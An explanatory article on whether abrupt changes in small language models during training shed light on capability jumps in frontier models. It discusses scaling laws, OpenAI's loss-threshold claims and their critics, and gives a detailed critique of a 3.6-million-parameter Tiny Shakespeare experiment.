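# What sudden changes early in the training of small language models show about capability jumps in frontier models

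## What does it mean for an ability to emerge?

In research on language models, emergence is the appearance of an ability that earlier or smaller versions of a model lacked. Researchers use the word both when a single model abruptly gains an ability partway through its training and when a large finished model has an ability that smaller finished models of the same kind lack. Much of the close study of abrupt change during training uses small models, which have between about one million and a few hundred million adjustable numbers. Claims about abilities that arrive with size mostly concern frontier models, the most capable AI systems at a given time and the ones that take the most computation to train. Some researchers treat the two kinds of emergence as one phenomenon. If they are right, cheap experiments on small models can show how frontier models gain new abilities.

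### How a language model learns

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token in a text. Tokens are usually words or parts of words, though some small experiments use single characters. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) uses the example of a text that begins "So long and thanks for". An imagined model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To produce text, the program draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end and repeats the process with the longer text.

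A neural network computes the probabilities through a long series of multiplications and additions, whose result depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. At the start of training, the parameters are random and the predictions are worthless. The network then processes a batch of text, and an algorithm adjusts each parameter slightly to make the tokens that actually came next more probable. One such update of all the parameters is called a step. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained models for 250,000 steps by default, using 512 passages of 1,024 tokens in each step.

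This stage, pretraining, has no goal other than next-token prediction. Nobody sets the network the task of learning arithmetic, but a model that reliably completes "The square root of 4 is" must have either memorised the answer or learned some arithmetic, and it can be hard to tell which from its output.

Most current language models are transformers, a type of network built around attention heads. At each position in a text, a head gives weights to the earlier positions and passes on information from those with high weight. One head may always attend to the previous token, while another may attend to a word that the model should copy. A head starts out spreading its weight roughly evenly, so any such pattern has to form during training.

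Developers save copies of a model during training, called checkpoints, which researchers can test like finished models. Pythia, a suite of openly available models, has 154 checkpoints per run: one before training, ten at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and then one every 1,000 steps until step 143,000. Runs differ by seed, the random number that sets the starting parameters and the order of the data. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested ten Pythia runs at each of five sizes. They found that the same ability appeared at quite different steps in different runs, and that it never appeared in some of the smallest models.

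### Loss, compute and scaling laws

The standard measure of progress in pretraining is the pretraining loss, which is a model's average surprise at the next token of text it has not seen. Surprise is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. In the textbook's example, the surprise is −ln 0.44, or 0.82, if the text goes on with "all", and −ln 0.08, or 2.53, if it goes on with "that". The loss over two texts, one with each continuation, is the average, 1.67. A model that was always certain and right would have a loss of zero, while one that spread its probability evenly over the 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary that Kaplan and colleagues used would have a loss of 10.8.

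Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A loss of 1.67 gives a perplexity of 5.3, which means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 5.3 equally likely tokens. Log-perplexity is another name for the loss. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), the chief scientist of OpenAI, treats perplexity and loss as equivalent and proposes them as a common measure for AI developers.

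Loss figures from different sources are rarely comparable, however. A model that predicts single characters from a set of 65 can score 4.2 by guessing at random, far below 10.8, only because it has fewer options. Loss also depends on the text being predicted. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, note that OpenAI measured its published losses on a fixed dataset from its own codebase, so they can't be compared with losses on web pages or Shakespeare.

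Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that go into training. A simple rule estimates it:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. *CWM* (2025), a paper on a model for writing code, derives the factor of six step by step. To make a prediction, the network multiplies each parameter by an input and adds the result to a sum, which takes two operations per parameter for each token. To learn from the prediction, the algorithm works out how the loss depends on the parameters and on the values passing through the network. This takes about twice as many operations, or four, bringing the total to six. GPT-3, OpenAI's model of 2020, had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, so the rule gives about 3.15 × 10²³ operations. The rule leaves out the operations that compare positions with one another inside the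 attention heads, which add little for short texts but more as texts get longer.

Loss falls with scale in a regular way, and researchers call the formulas that describe the fall scaling laws. The best-known form comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, who trained over 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters:

L(N,D) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

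L is the loss at the end of training. E is the part that no model can remove, because text is never fully predictable. A/N^a is the penalty for having only N parameters, and B/D^b is the penalty for training on only D tokens. The researchers estimate the constants E, A, B, a and b from the data. As N and D grow, both penalties shrink smoothly towards zero. Using a related formula, Kaplan and colleagues found that doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by about 0.95 when nothing else limits the model. Some of their trends spanned more than seven orders of magnitude.

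This smoothness makes sudden abilities puzzling. The loss, which training minimizes, falls steadily with scale, but scores on particular tasks sometimes stay flat and then jump.

Scaling laws describe existing models better than they forecast new ones. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tested the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues on runs larger than those used to fit it, and the errors grew as the gap in compute widened. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) recovered a scaling law from models of 4 to 34 million parameters and checked it on models of up to 268 million. They needed 256 combinations of training settings, such as the learning rate, at each scale to get an accurate law, and with four combinations no law was visible. So very small models can also follow a regular loss curve, but a carelessly tuned one may have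 a loss far from that curve.

### Two meanings of emergence

The usual definition, from *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022), is that an ability is emergent if it is "not present in smaller models but is ...". The idea goes back to the physicist Philip Anderson, who argued in his 1972 essay "More Is Different" that large systems can behave in ways that knowledge of their parts does not reveal.

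Wei and colleagues plotted test scores against training compute, with each point representing a separate, fully trained model. On three-digit addition and subtraction, for example, versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero across several orders of magnitude of compute, until the 13-billion-parameter version scored well above chance. Suddenness is not part of the definition, but Wei and colleagues add that performance stays near chance up to a critical scale and then rises well above it. They call this a phase transition, a physics term for an abrupt change of a whole system at a critical value, as when water boils.

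Their definition compares models of different scales and does not depend on how an ability develops during any one training run. Suppose one large model learned to add within a few hundred steps, and another learned gradually over months. If both can add at the end of training and smaller models in their families cannot, the ability is emergent in both cases.

Emergence during training needs its own definition. Baherwani and colleagues define it as the earliest training step at which a model, given the beginning of a text, assigns the highest probability to the correct next token. Since they can test only saved checkpoints, they place this point midway between the last checkpoint that fails and the first that succeeds. For most of a Pythia run, "sudden" therefore means within 1,000 of 143,000 steps, or under one per cent of training, and changes inside that window can't be observed.

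The two meanings differ in more than which term of the scaling law changes. Training time cannot simply stand in for D, because a half-trained large model is not exactly equivalent to a finished model trained on half the data. Hoffmann and colleagues point out that a checkpoint partway through a long run has a higher loss than a model whose whole training was planned to end at that number of tokens. This is because developers gradually lower the learning rate, the size of each adjustment, towards the end of a run, which the checkpoint has not reached.

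The word also has a looser use. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) observes that authors apply it to any capacity that nobody explicitly trained a model to have. Such an ability can develop gradually.

### From small models to frontier models

The argument that links the two meanings has three steps:

1. Small models change abruptly during training.
2. Large models gain abilities abruptly as scale increases.
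3. Therefore both are one phenomenon, and researchers can study the second by experimenting on the first.

In *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, Hong and Hong (2025) report an early transition in a model of 3.6 million parameters. They describe small models as "practical laboratories" and emergent dynamics as "scale-invariant in form", but concede that nobody has tested whether their result extends to larger models. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) takes a similar view, shifting the focus away from model size and treating emergent abilities as phase transitions that occur during training. Small models are also practical to study, since Lourie and colleagues report that one with 4 million parameters trains in under an hour on a single graphics processor.

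For the argument to work, the change in small models must be fast compared with the rest of the run, and checkpoints must be close enough together to show it. The change should recur with different seeds. It should also still appear under a different scoring method, because a pass-or-fail score can jump while the probability of the right answer rises only gradually. Finally, the change must be in an ability, because a statistic computed from a model's output can change sharply at some step without the model being able to do anything new.

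The claim about large models is harder to check because each data point requires a full training run. To distinguish a sudden jump from a steep but gradual improvement, researchers need several models from one family, trained the same way and closely spaced in size, and such series are rare. On a test of word meaning in context, Wei and colleagues cite the improvement between two versions of Google's model PaLM, with 62 billion and 540 billion parameters. The larger version took roughly eight times the compute, and they report no model in between. The improvement must also come from size. On 14 tasks, the 62-billion-parameter PaLM beat chance, while GPT-3 and another Google model, LaMDA, stayed near chance despite having more than twice as many parameters. Wei and colleagues suggest that better training data and differences in design may explain this. The size at which an ability appears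 therefore depends on the model family and how it is trained.

Even if both claims hold, the conclusion does not follow, because many unrelated processes produce a flat line followed by a steep rise. In a phase transition, the change occurs when the quantity being varied, called the control parameter, reaches a critical value. Hong and Hong vary training time, while Wei and colleagues vary model size and compute. The two kinds of jump would be one phenomenon only if the same internal change caused both and some rule related training time to model size and compute.

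One candidate for such a rule is that larger models acquire an ability earlier in training. Baherwani and colleagues found that they do on average, and that they acquire it in more of their runs. Finished large models could then have an ability that finished small ones lack simply because training ended before the small models acquired it. This links the two meanings, though the largest model in the study had 410 million parameters. Another candidate is that abilities depend on the loss alone. Wei and colleagues also plotted scores on a broad knowledge test against perplexity, and for the two model families they compared, the curves looked much like those against compute. If the loss alone matters, a checkpoint of a large model and a finished smaller model with equal loss should be able to do the same things. Lourie and colleagues assume this correspondence, but only for models that share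 the same pretraining data, so the assumption doesn't cover a comparison between a model trained on Shakespeare's plays and a frontier model.

This conclusion is also in tension with the definition it relies on. Wei and colleagues define emergent abilities as those that nobody could have predicted by extrapolating from the scores of smaller models. If a small model never acquires such an ability, researchers cannot watch the ability form in that model. At most, they can watch a simpler ability form, and they must then argue that the missing one forms in the same way. That might be enough to explain a jump in a frontier model after it happens, but forecasting one would also require a quantity that can be measured in the small model and that determines when the large one will change.

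## What capability jumps are claimed for frontier models?

The best-known evidence that large models gain abilities suddenly dates from 2022, when GPT-3 and PaLM were frontier models. OpenAI made the boldest current claim in November 2026. The older results relate abilities to training compute, while OpenAI relates them to pretraining loss.

### The 2022 evidence

Wei and colleagues mostly gathered results that other teams had published. They covered five model families: OpenAI's GPT-3, Google's LaMDA and PaLM, and DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla. In the main tests, the prompt contained a few solved examples and the model had to complete a new one without further training. For each ability, they listed the scale at which it first appeared. A selection:

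| Ability | Family | Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising toxic comments | Gopher | 7.1 billion | 1.3 × 10²² |
| Three-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10²² |
| Four- and five-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| Exam questions averaged over 57 subjects | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| Answering questions truthfully | Gopher | 280 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ |
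| Judging word meaning in context | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |
| Maths word problems, with written reasoning | LaMDA | 68 billion | 1.3 × 10²³ |
| Eight-digit addition, fine-tuned to write out the steps | LaMDA | 40 million | 8.9 × 10¹⁹ |

These thresholds span a factor of about 28,000 in compute, so language models do not become capable at a single scale. Thresholds also differ between model families. LaMDA needed about 10²³ operations for three-digit arithmetic, more than four times as many as GPT-3. The lowest threshold was for writing out the steps of an addition, which began to help in a small model with 40 million parameters.

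The thresholds are less exact than they look in the table. GPT-3's two largest versions have 13 and 175 billion parameters, so an ability listed at 175 billion could have appeared at any size in between. Wei and colleagues also warned that scoring only the final answer can make gradual improvement look abrupt.

"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" also counts a technique as emergent if it helps only large models. For example, in one set of experiments, fine-tuning on tasks phrased as instructions made models of 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at unfamiliar tasks, and helped only at around 10²³ FLOPs of training compute. Soon afterwards, another team got the same behaviour from smaller models of a different design, which showed that the threshold depended on how the models were built.

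None of these abilities would set a frontier model apart today. Compute has also become a poorer guide to what a model can do. In December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year each took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*). That is at most 40 times the compute of PaLM, which could barely judge the meaning of a word in context. Better training methods account for much of the difference in ability, and a chart of ability against compute doesn't show them.

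### OpenAI's thresholds

Pachocki proposes loss as the better yardstick. In his view, the many techniques of modern AI mostly harness an intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a predictor on a very large body of data, so progress in prediction is the thing to track. Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen*, lists the losses he published, along with the abilities that he says came with them. The perplexities here assume natural logarithms:

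| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Model | Associated ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| about 0.99 | 2.69 | GPT-3.5 | fluent conversation |
| about 0.91 | 2.48 | GPT-4 | useful written reasoning, the starting point for later reasoning models |
| below 0.8 | below 2.23 | recent models | large advances in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| about 0.76 | 2.14 | a newer model | groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems |
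| 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | future models | further transformative abilities, not specified |

The mathematics results most resemble a jump. According to 虎嗅网's *留给人类的时间不多了，AI领域2027年或迎来“雪崩式”加速* (2026), OpenAI had been trying its models on open problems for more than a year when it switched to a model with a loss of about 0.76. Solutions then appeared one after another in a single Slack thread. Pachocki argues by analogy that research on training methods could see a similar burst of results as early as 2027.

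He doesn't know which abilities will arrive between 0.68 and 0.70, and he suspects that nobody is testing for them yet. Models are already close to that range. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports a loss of 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 0.732 for an unreleased OpenAI model from November. The unreleased model is almost halfway from Astra's loss to 0.70.

This claim differs from the one made in 2022, because Wei and colleagues compared sizes within a family, whereas OpenAI's models are successive generations, each with its own data, design and training methods. OpenAI plotted the models' losses by date. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, says he would love to see the same plot with training compute on the horizontal axis, which would show how much of the fall came from scale. As it stands, the claim is that abilities appear at particular losses, however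 a developer reaches them. Earlier studies had looked for such loss thresholds in far smaller models, under more controlled conditions.

### How much is 0.15?

Loss fell by 0.15 between GPT-4 and the model that began solving open problems, which looks small beside the achievements in the right-hand column. Raschka confirms that the chart uses natural logarithms, so perplexity fell from about 2.48 to 2.14, and the geometric mean probability of the correct token rose from 40 to 47 per cent.

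Over a longer text, though, small gains per token multiply. Across 100 tokens of code, the total surprise falls from 91 to 76, a drop of 15. The newer model therefore assigns the whole passage a probability about 3.3 million (e¹⁵) times as high as GPT-4 did.

An average also doesn't show which tokens the gains came from. Many tokens in a program are easy to predict, such as a closing bracket or a variable name that has just appeared. If all the improvement came from the hardest 5 per cent of tokens, the average surprise on those tokens would have to fall by 3, enough to raise the probability of a right answer from 2 per cent to 40 per cent. A model with that improvement might well do things that GPT-4 could not.

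The relative size of the drop also depends on the floor, the part of the loss that no model can remove, written E in the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues. If the floor for OpenAI's code were 0.60, the removable loss would have fallen from 0.31 to 0.16, or by about half. With a floor of 0.30, it would have fallen by only a quarter. Cornelißen reports that Pachocki concedes that nobody knows the floor, and that small improvements close to it would correspond to large leaps. The modest change in loss is therefore not evidence against a jump in ability, but it also gives no reason to expect one at 0.76 or 0.70.

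### Doubts about the measurement

Critics have questioned whether the losses are comparable even among OpenAI's own models. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects several of their objections. One is that the chart may not correct for a change in tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used the same tokenizer, but GPT-4o used a newer one.

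The correction could matter because loss is an average per token. Suppose the old tokenizer splits a file into 1,000 tokens and a model's total loss on the file is 910, or 0.91 per token. If the new tokenizer splits the same file into 950 tokens and the total stays the same, the loss per token rises to 0.96, although the model predicts the file equally well. Newer tokenizers usually produce fewer tokens, so an uncorrected switch would probably have hidden some progress around GPT-4o. It would not explain the steep fall of 2026 unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again.

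OpenAI also acknowledges that it held out only a small amount of data for the test. Chance is less of a problem here because all the models are tested on the same text, so an unusually easy or hard choice of files affects them all. A more serious risk is that the sample is unrepresentative. If it favours a skill that recent models have been trained in, their losses will fall faster than their general ability rises.

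Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford who writes on AI risk, worries that the shape of the whole curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but allows that it is possible. One possible mechanism, Ord says, is that OpenAI measures loss on code, and developers now train their models on more code than they used to. The best available reply is Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, posted in November 2026. Ivanov measured the losses of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, on web text, code and a miscellaneous mix, using only material that postdates the models' training data. The three losses rose and fell closely together. That makes Ord's mechanism less likely, though it doesn't settle the matter for OpenAI's models, whose training data is secret.

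A lower loss can also go with more mistakes. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows that the model with the lower perplexity is not always the more accurate one, because perplexity depends on confidence as well as correctness. On ten yes-or-no questions, a model that gives the right answer a probability of 0.55 every time gets all ten right, with a loss of 0.60. A model that gives the right answer a probability of 0.99 on nine questions and 0.01 on the tenth gets one wrong, but its loss is only 0.47. In a more extreme example from Ivanov, a model that never outputs the letter Z has infinite perplexity but can still be arbitrarily capable.

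Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on the dangers of AI, raised the objection most relevant to forecasting when he remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss. OpenAI did predict GPT-4's performance on part of a coding test before finishing the model, but the ability labels in Pachocki's account were added after the models were built. Almost any smoothly falling curve would seem to have thresholds if it had only a handful of points and someone could freely choose what to write beside each.

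Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and lead author on the 2020 scaling-law paper, considers loss more informative. He writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. This is compatible with Yudkowsky's remark, because one can forecast a model's general strength without naming any new ability. Pachocki's prediction for 0.68 to 0.70 is also general, and it would be hard to prove wrong.

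### What post-training adds

Pretraining loss measures a model before post-training, which for recent models includes extensive reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks such as mathematics and programming, and an algorithm strengthens whatever led to good results. Pachocki acknowledges that written reasoning dramatically improves a model's abilities without lowering perplexity.

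Anthropic's figures show how much the loss misses. They use the company's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale on which the research group Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks. 机器之心 give the following values. Losses are comparable only within one company:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capabilities index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
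| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

From GPT-4o to o3, the index rose by 22 points while the loss barely changed. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3 but scored 12 points lower. According to Faisal, Kaplan concludes that a model's loss sets a rough minimum for its abilities but no maximum. Mowshowitz finds that loss also changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time came from post-training and the move to reasoning models. The loss began to fall steeply only with GPT-5.3.

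The system that solved open problems had a better base model than its predecessors, but by late 2026 it had also benefited from two more years of work on reinforcement learning. This weakens the case for reading 0.76 as a threshold. An old base model at 0.91 with the newest post-training might solve some of the same problems, and a base model at 0.76 with post-training from 2023 might solve none.

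Ivanov tried to separate the two influences. The analysis took 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with between 8 billion and a trillion parameters, and fitted a linear formula:

index score = a + b × log-perplexity of the base model + c × release date

Ivanov estimates that models whose base models predict text equally well, as measured by perplexity adjusted for differences between tokenizers, gained 6.9 points a year (95 per cent confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight reasoning models as a group improved by 13.3 points a year. The first rate is 52 per cent of the second (interval 35 to 75), so roughly half of the progress would have continued even if base models had stopped getting better at prediction.

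The formula accounts for 90 per cent of the variation in scores (R² = 0.90). But the sample is only nineteen models, and release date is a proxy for everything that improved over time apart from the base model's loss. Ivanov is also unsure whether the result applies to the leading companies' closed models. If the estimate holds even approximately at the frontier, a given loss will correspond to higher scores each year, and any loss threshold for an ability will rise as post-training improves.

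### A jump or a faster trend

People who see far more progress in a year than they expected may call it a jump when it is an acceleration. Suppose the index has been rising by 16.6 points a year, which is Epoch's estimate for the frontier as quoted by Ivanov. If one model gains an extra 10 points and the old pace then resumes, that is a jump. If the pace doubles instead, the index will also be 10 points above the old trend after about seven months. At that point the index is the same in both cases, and they can be distinguished only by the scores of the models released in between.

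The intermediate models that Anthropic has disclosed look more like a faster trend than a jump. On its internal index, Fable 5 scored 169.9 in June 2026, Fable 5.1 scored 174.6 in August and Opus 5.5 scored 177.4 in September. Fable 5.2, the strongest released model, scored 179.4. Three unreleased models reached 175.8 in August, 181.8 in September and 186.3 in November, 机器之心 reports. From Fable 5 to Opus 5.5, scores rose at about 30 points a year, faster than Epoch's 16.6, though the company's index may not match Epoch's scale exactly. No single step in either series is much larger than the others. Among the released models, the largest gain, from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1, came with the smallest fall in loss, from 0.250 to 0.248. If general ability depended on crossing particular loss values, that step should have produced one of the smallest gains.

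METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, gave a similar description in its November 2026 assessment of Anthropic. It estimated that the abilities of the company's models had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, according to 虎嗅网. METR considers AI's help with research a likely cause, but says the evidence does not rule out other explanations. This kind of acceleration does not require a threshold inside any model, because it can occur when better models speed up the research that produces the next ones.

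A separate METR analysis compared how fast the loss of OpenAI's models was falling with how fast their abilities were improving. Since early 2026 the loss had been falling about 4 to 10 times faster than before, but the rise in scores on the Epoch index had not sped up nearly as much. Either part of the fall in loss reflects something other than ability, as Ord suspects, or the same fall now comes with a smaller gain on the index.

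However, because the index combines many benchmarks, a sudden gain in one field barely moves it, so the total can grow smoothly despite a real jump in mathematics. Some abilities do improve gradually even when researchers measure them separately. OpenAI found that as loss falls, its models get steadily better at complex reasoning done without writing out the steps.

The run of solved problems at a loss of 0.76 could come from either abrupt or steady improvement. Mathematicians have already solved the easier problems, so a model that improves steadily will solve no open problems for years, and then several in quick succession once it passes the level at which human efforts stopped. Such a burst would not require an abrupt change in the model. To rule this out, OpenAI would have to test a series of models with losses between 0.91 and 0.76 on the same problems, along with easier ones that would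 show partial progress, giving each model the same post-training and number of attempts.

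## What happened in the 3.6-million-parameter experiment?

Small models make closely spaced measurements practical, and Hong and Hong took such measurements of their 3.6-million-parameter transformer in November 2025. They asked whether models this small go through phase transitions, how early the transitions occur, and whether they are visible when training steps are plotted on a linear scale, rather than the logarithmic scale Wei and colleagues used for compute.

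### The model and the measures

The transformer has eight layers with six attention heads each, and a context of 128 characters. Hong and Hong trained it with five seeds to predict the next character in Tiny Shakespeare, a file of about 1.1 million characters, 65 of them distinct. At each checkpoint, they had the model generate 30,000 characters and looked for a transition in the statistics of that text.

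Tao Hong, one of the two researchers, had already studied the same design alone in *Coherent Wave Dynamics and Language Generation of a Generative Pre-trained Transformer* (2023). In that study, Hong stopped training at three points and compared the misspellings in the generated text. The 2025 experiment follows the change across many more checkpoints and adds new measures.

A program split the text into words at spaces and punctuation marks. A word counted as correct if it occurred anywhere in Tiny Shakespeare, so "the the the" contains three correct words. Hong and Hong computed the average length of the correct words and counted the distinct correct words and distinct incorrect words in each sample.

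Two further measures describe how evenly the words are spread. Hong and Hong divided the text into windows of 21 words and counted the correct words in each. They then calculated the index of dispersion:

D = variance of the counts / mean of the counts

The benchmark is the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare, independent events, such as misprints per page in a book. Its variance equals its mean, so D, the variance divided by the mean, is 1. Events that come in clumps give a D above 1. Counts that vary less than Poisson counts give a D below 1, and Hong and Hong call these sub-Poisson. They did the same for incorrect words.

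The last measure, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, compares the whole histogram of counts with a Poisson distribution that has the same mean:

KL = Σ q(n) × ln[q(n) / P(n)]

Here q(n) is the share of windows that contain n correct words, and P(n) is the share expected under the Poisson distribution. The KL divergence is zero only if the two match exactly. It can detect differences that dispersion misses, because two histograms can have the same variance but different shapes.

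### What changed around step 250

At step 150 the model mostly wrote single letters and malformed fragments. By step 250, "to", "is" and "my" had appeared among the errors, and by step 350 "you", "the" and "and" were the most common words. The average length of correct words rose along an S-shaped curve from about 1.5 to about 2.5 characters. Hong and Hong also tracked the word "you". The model first wrote "y", then briefly "yo", and the full word became common as the two fragments declined.

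The number of different incorrect words stayed level for 200 steps, peaked near step 250 and then fell. The number of different correct words grew quickly at first, slowed between steps 100 and 250, and sped up again until about step 400. Dispersion fell from about 1 to well below 1 for correct words and rose from below 1 to about 1 for incorrect words. KL divergence rose sharply for correct words and fell towards zero for incorrect ones. Hong and Hong place the transition at steps 230 to 250.

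Hong and Hong's best argument is that so many measures agree. They saw the same pattern in all five seeds while the loss fell smoothly, which rules out a quirk of one random start. The model also seemed to get worse before it got better. The variety of misspellings peaked during the transition, and the dispersion of correct words began to fall, went back towards 1, then settled at a lower level. Steady learning doesn't obviously produce such a setback. Hong and Hong compare it to a physical system crossing a barrier between two stable states, and to grokking, in which a network that has memorised its training examples suddenly begins to answer new ones correctly.

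The agreement among these measures is weaker evidence than it looks, because they all come from the same text and the same correct-or-incorrect labels. If the share of correct words rises quickly, most of the measures will change at about the same time. The labels are also all-or-nothing, since one wrong letter makes a word incorrect. Hong and Hong nevertheless present the measures as continuous ones that avoid Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo's objection to all-or-nothing scoring.

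The timing is also less exact than "230 to 250" suggests. Hong and Hong describe step 300 as "approaching transition" and say that step 350 coincides precisely with the sharp changes in dispersion and KL divergence. The growth in correct vocabulary lasts from step 250 to step 400, a quarter of the 600-step run.

As for the setback, the number of different misspellings could peak even if the model made fewer mistakes, as long as they were more varied. Accuracy could also dip even though the model had learned something. Many of the early correct words were single letters, which are easy to get right, and the model would get more words wrong when it started to attempt longer ones.

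Hong and Hong acknowledge several limits. They tested one architecture on one dataset. Their model used single characters as tokens, while practical language models use larger tokens. Their fixed word list can count a valid but rare word as an error. Since they measured only the output, they don't know what changed inside the network.

### How rising accuracy flips the dispersion

The following calculation is not Hong and Hong's. Suppose that each word is correct with probability p, independently of the others. The number of correct words in a window of 21 then follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in 21 tosses of a biased coin. Its mean is 21p and its variance is 21p(1 − p). The incorrect words have a mean of 21(1 − p) and the same variance. Dividing variance by mean gives:

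D for correct words = 1 − p

D for incorrect words = p

The KL divergences follow from the same assumption:

| Share of words correct | D, correct words | D, incorrect words | KL, correct words | KL, incorrect words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.003 | 0.75 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 90% | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.003 |

When p is 0.1, correct words look nearly Poisson and incorrect words are strongly sub-Poisson, and the reverse is true when p is 0.9. Rising accuracy alone therefore produces the flip that Hong and Hong report, and would do so even if accuracy rose gradually from 10 to 90 per cent over a million steps. It also produces the long-run changes in KL divergence.

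Hong and Hong interpret the low dispersion of correct words late in training as a sign of regular, structured usage. The calculation has no such structure, because every word is independent of its neighbours, but the count still has little room to vary once 19 of every 21 words are correct. The Poisson distribution suits rare events, and correct words are no longer rare at that point.

Real words in a text do depend on one another, but part of the result survives without independence. In a window of fixed length the two counts always add up to 21, so they have the same variance whatever the pattern of words. The ratio of the two dispersions is therefore always:

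D for incorrect words / D for correct words = p / (1 − p)

The two dispersions swap exactly when half of the words are correct. Hong and Hong describe the incorrect words at step 300 as still sub-Poisson and the correct ones as still near Poisson, so fewer than half of the words were correct. The swap must therefore have come after step 300 and cannot be part of an event at steps 230 to 250.

The 2023 results fit the table. Hong found the early pattern in a barely trained model and the late pattern in a well-trained one. In a model between the two, both kinds of word were sub-Poisson, as in the middle row. The 2023 windows were 7 to 21 characters long, not 21 words, so the exact formula doesn't apply, but the same reasoning does, because whichever kind of word is rare will look roughly Poisson. However, the intermediate model had reached 1,000 on Hong's count of training, whereas the flip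 in the 2025 experiment was complete by 599. The different windows may explain the gap.

The calculation takes accuracy as given, so it cannot explain why the model learned to spell when it did or how quickly. It also doesn't explain the growth in word length. If accuracy only rises, the dispersion of correct words should fall steadily, yet Hong and Hong saw it return towards 1 for a time. A dip in accuracy would produce that return, and so would differences in accuracy between passages. For example, if half the windows came from passages with 60 per cent of words correct and half from passages with 40 per cent, dispersion would be about 0.9, compared with 0.5 for evenly mixed text.

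Neither explanation accounts for the KL divergence, which peaked just as dispersion returned to 1. Under either one, the counts would look more like a Poisson distribution, so KL divergence would fall. Text that repeats itself could produce both a dispersion near 1 and a high KL divergence. If its windows alternated between 7 and 14 correct words, for example, dispersion would be 1.17 and KL divergence about 2. Whether the generated text repeated itself depends on how the program chose each character.

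### Decoding, steps and short words

Hong and Hong's description of how they generated text is contradictory. They give their settings as "temperature T=1.0, greedy top-1 unless otherwise noted". Temperature 1 means drawing at random from the model's probabilities. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable character, so temperature has no effect, because it never changes which character is most probable. Greedy decoding also gives the same text every time, according to Columbia University's *COMS 4705* course notes. If the model can use only the previous 128 characters, that text must eventually loop, because once the same 128 characters recur, everything after them recurs too.

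The choice between random sampling and greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable character, affects how sudden the change looks. Suppose that at each letter of a three-letter word the model gives the right character a probability of 0.45 and its closest rival 0.50. Random sampling spells the word correctly 9 per cent of the time, and greedy decoding never does. If a little more training swaps the two probabilities, sampling succeeds 12.5 per cent of the time and greedy decoding succeeds every time.

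Sampling seems more likely than greedy decoding, which would make it hard to get a wide and changing variety of misspellings. Hong's 2023 paper also describes generation as a random process. But sampled text depends on the temperature as well. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) reports that coherent text appears only in a narrow temperature range between repetition and incoherence. Hong and Hong accept that another decoding method might move the transition, though they expect it to persist.

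They also use "epoch" and "step" for the same thing. An epoch is normally one full pass through the training data. In 2023, Hong used 64 passages of 128 characters per step, or 8,192 characters, so one pass through the training portion of about a million characters takes 123 steps. At this batch size, a transition after 240 steps would come after about two passes through the plays, rather than the 240 passes that 240 true epochs would mean.

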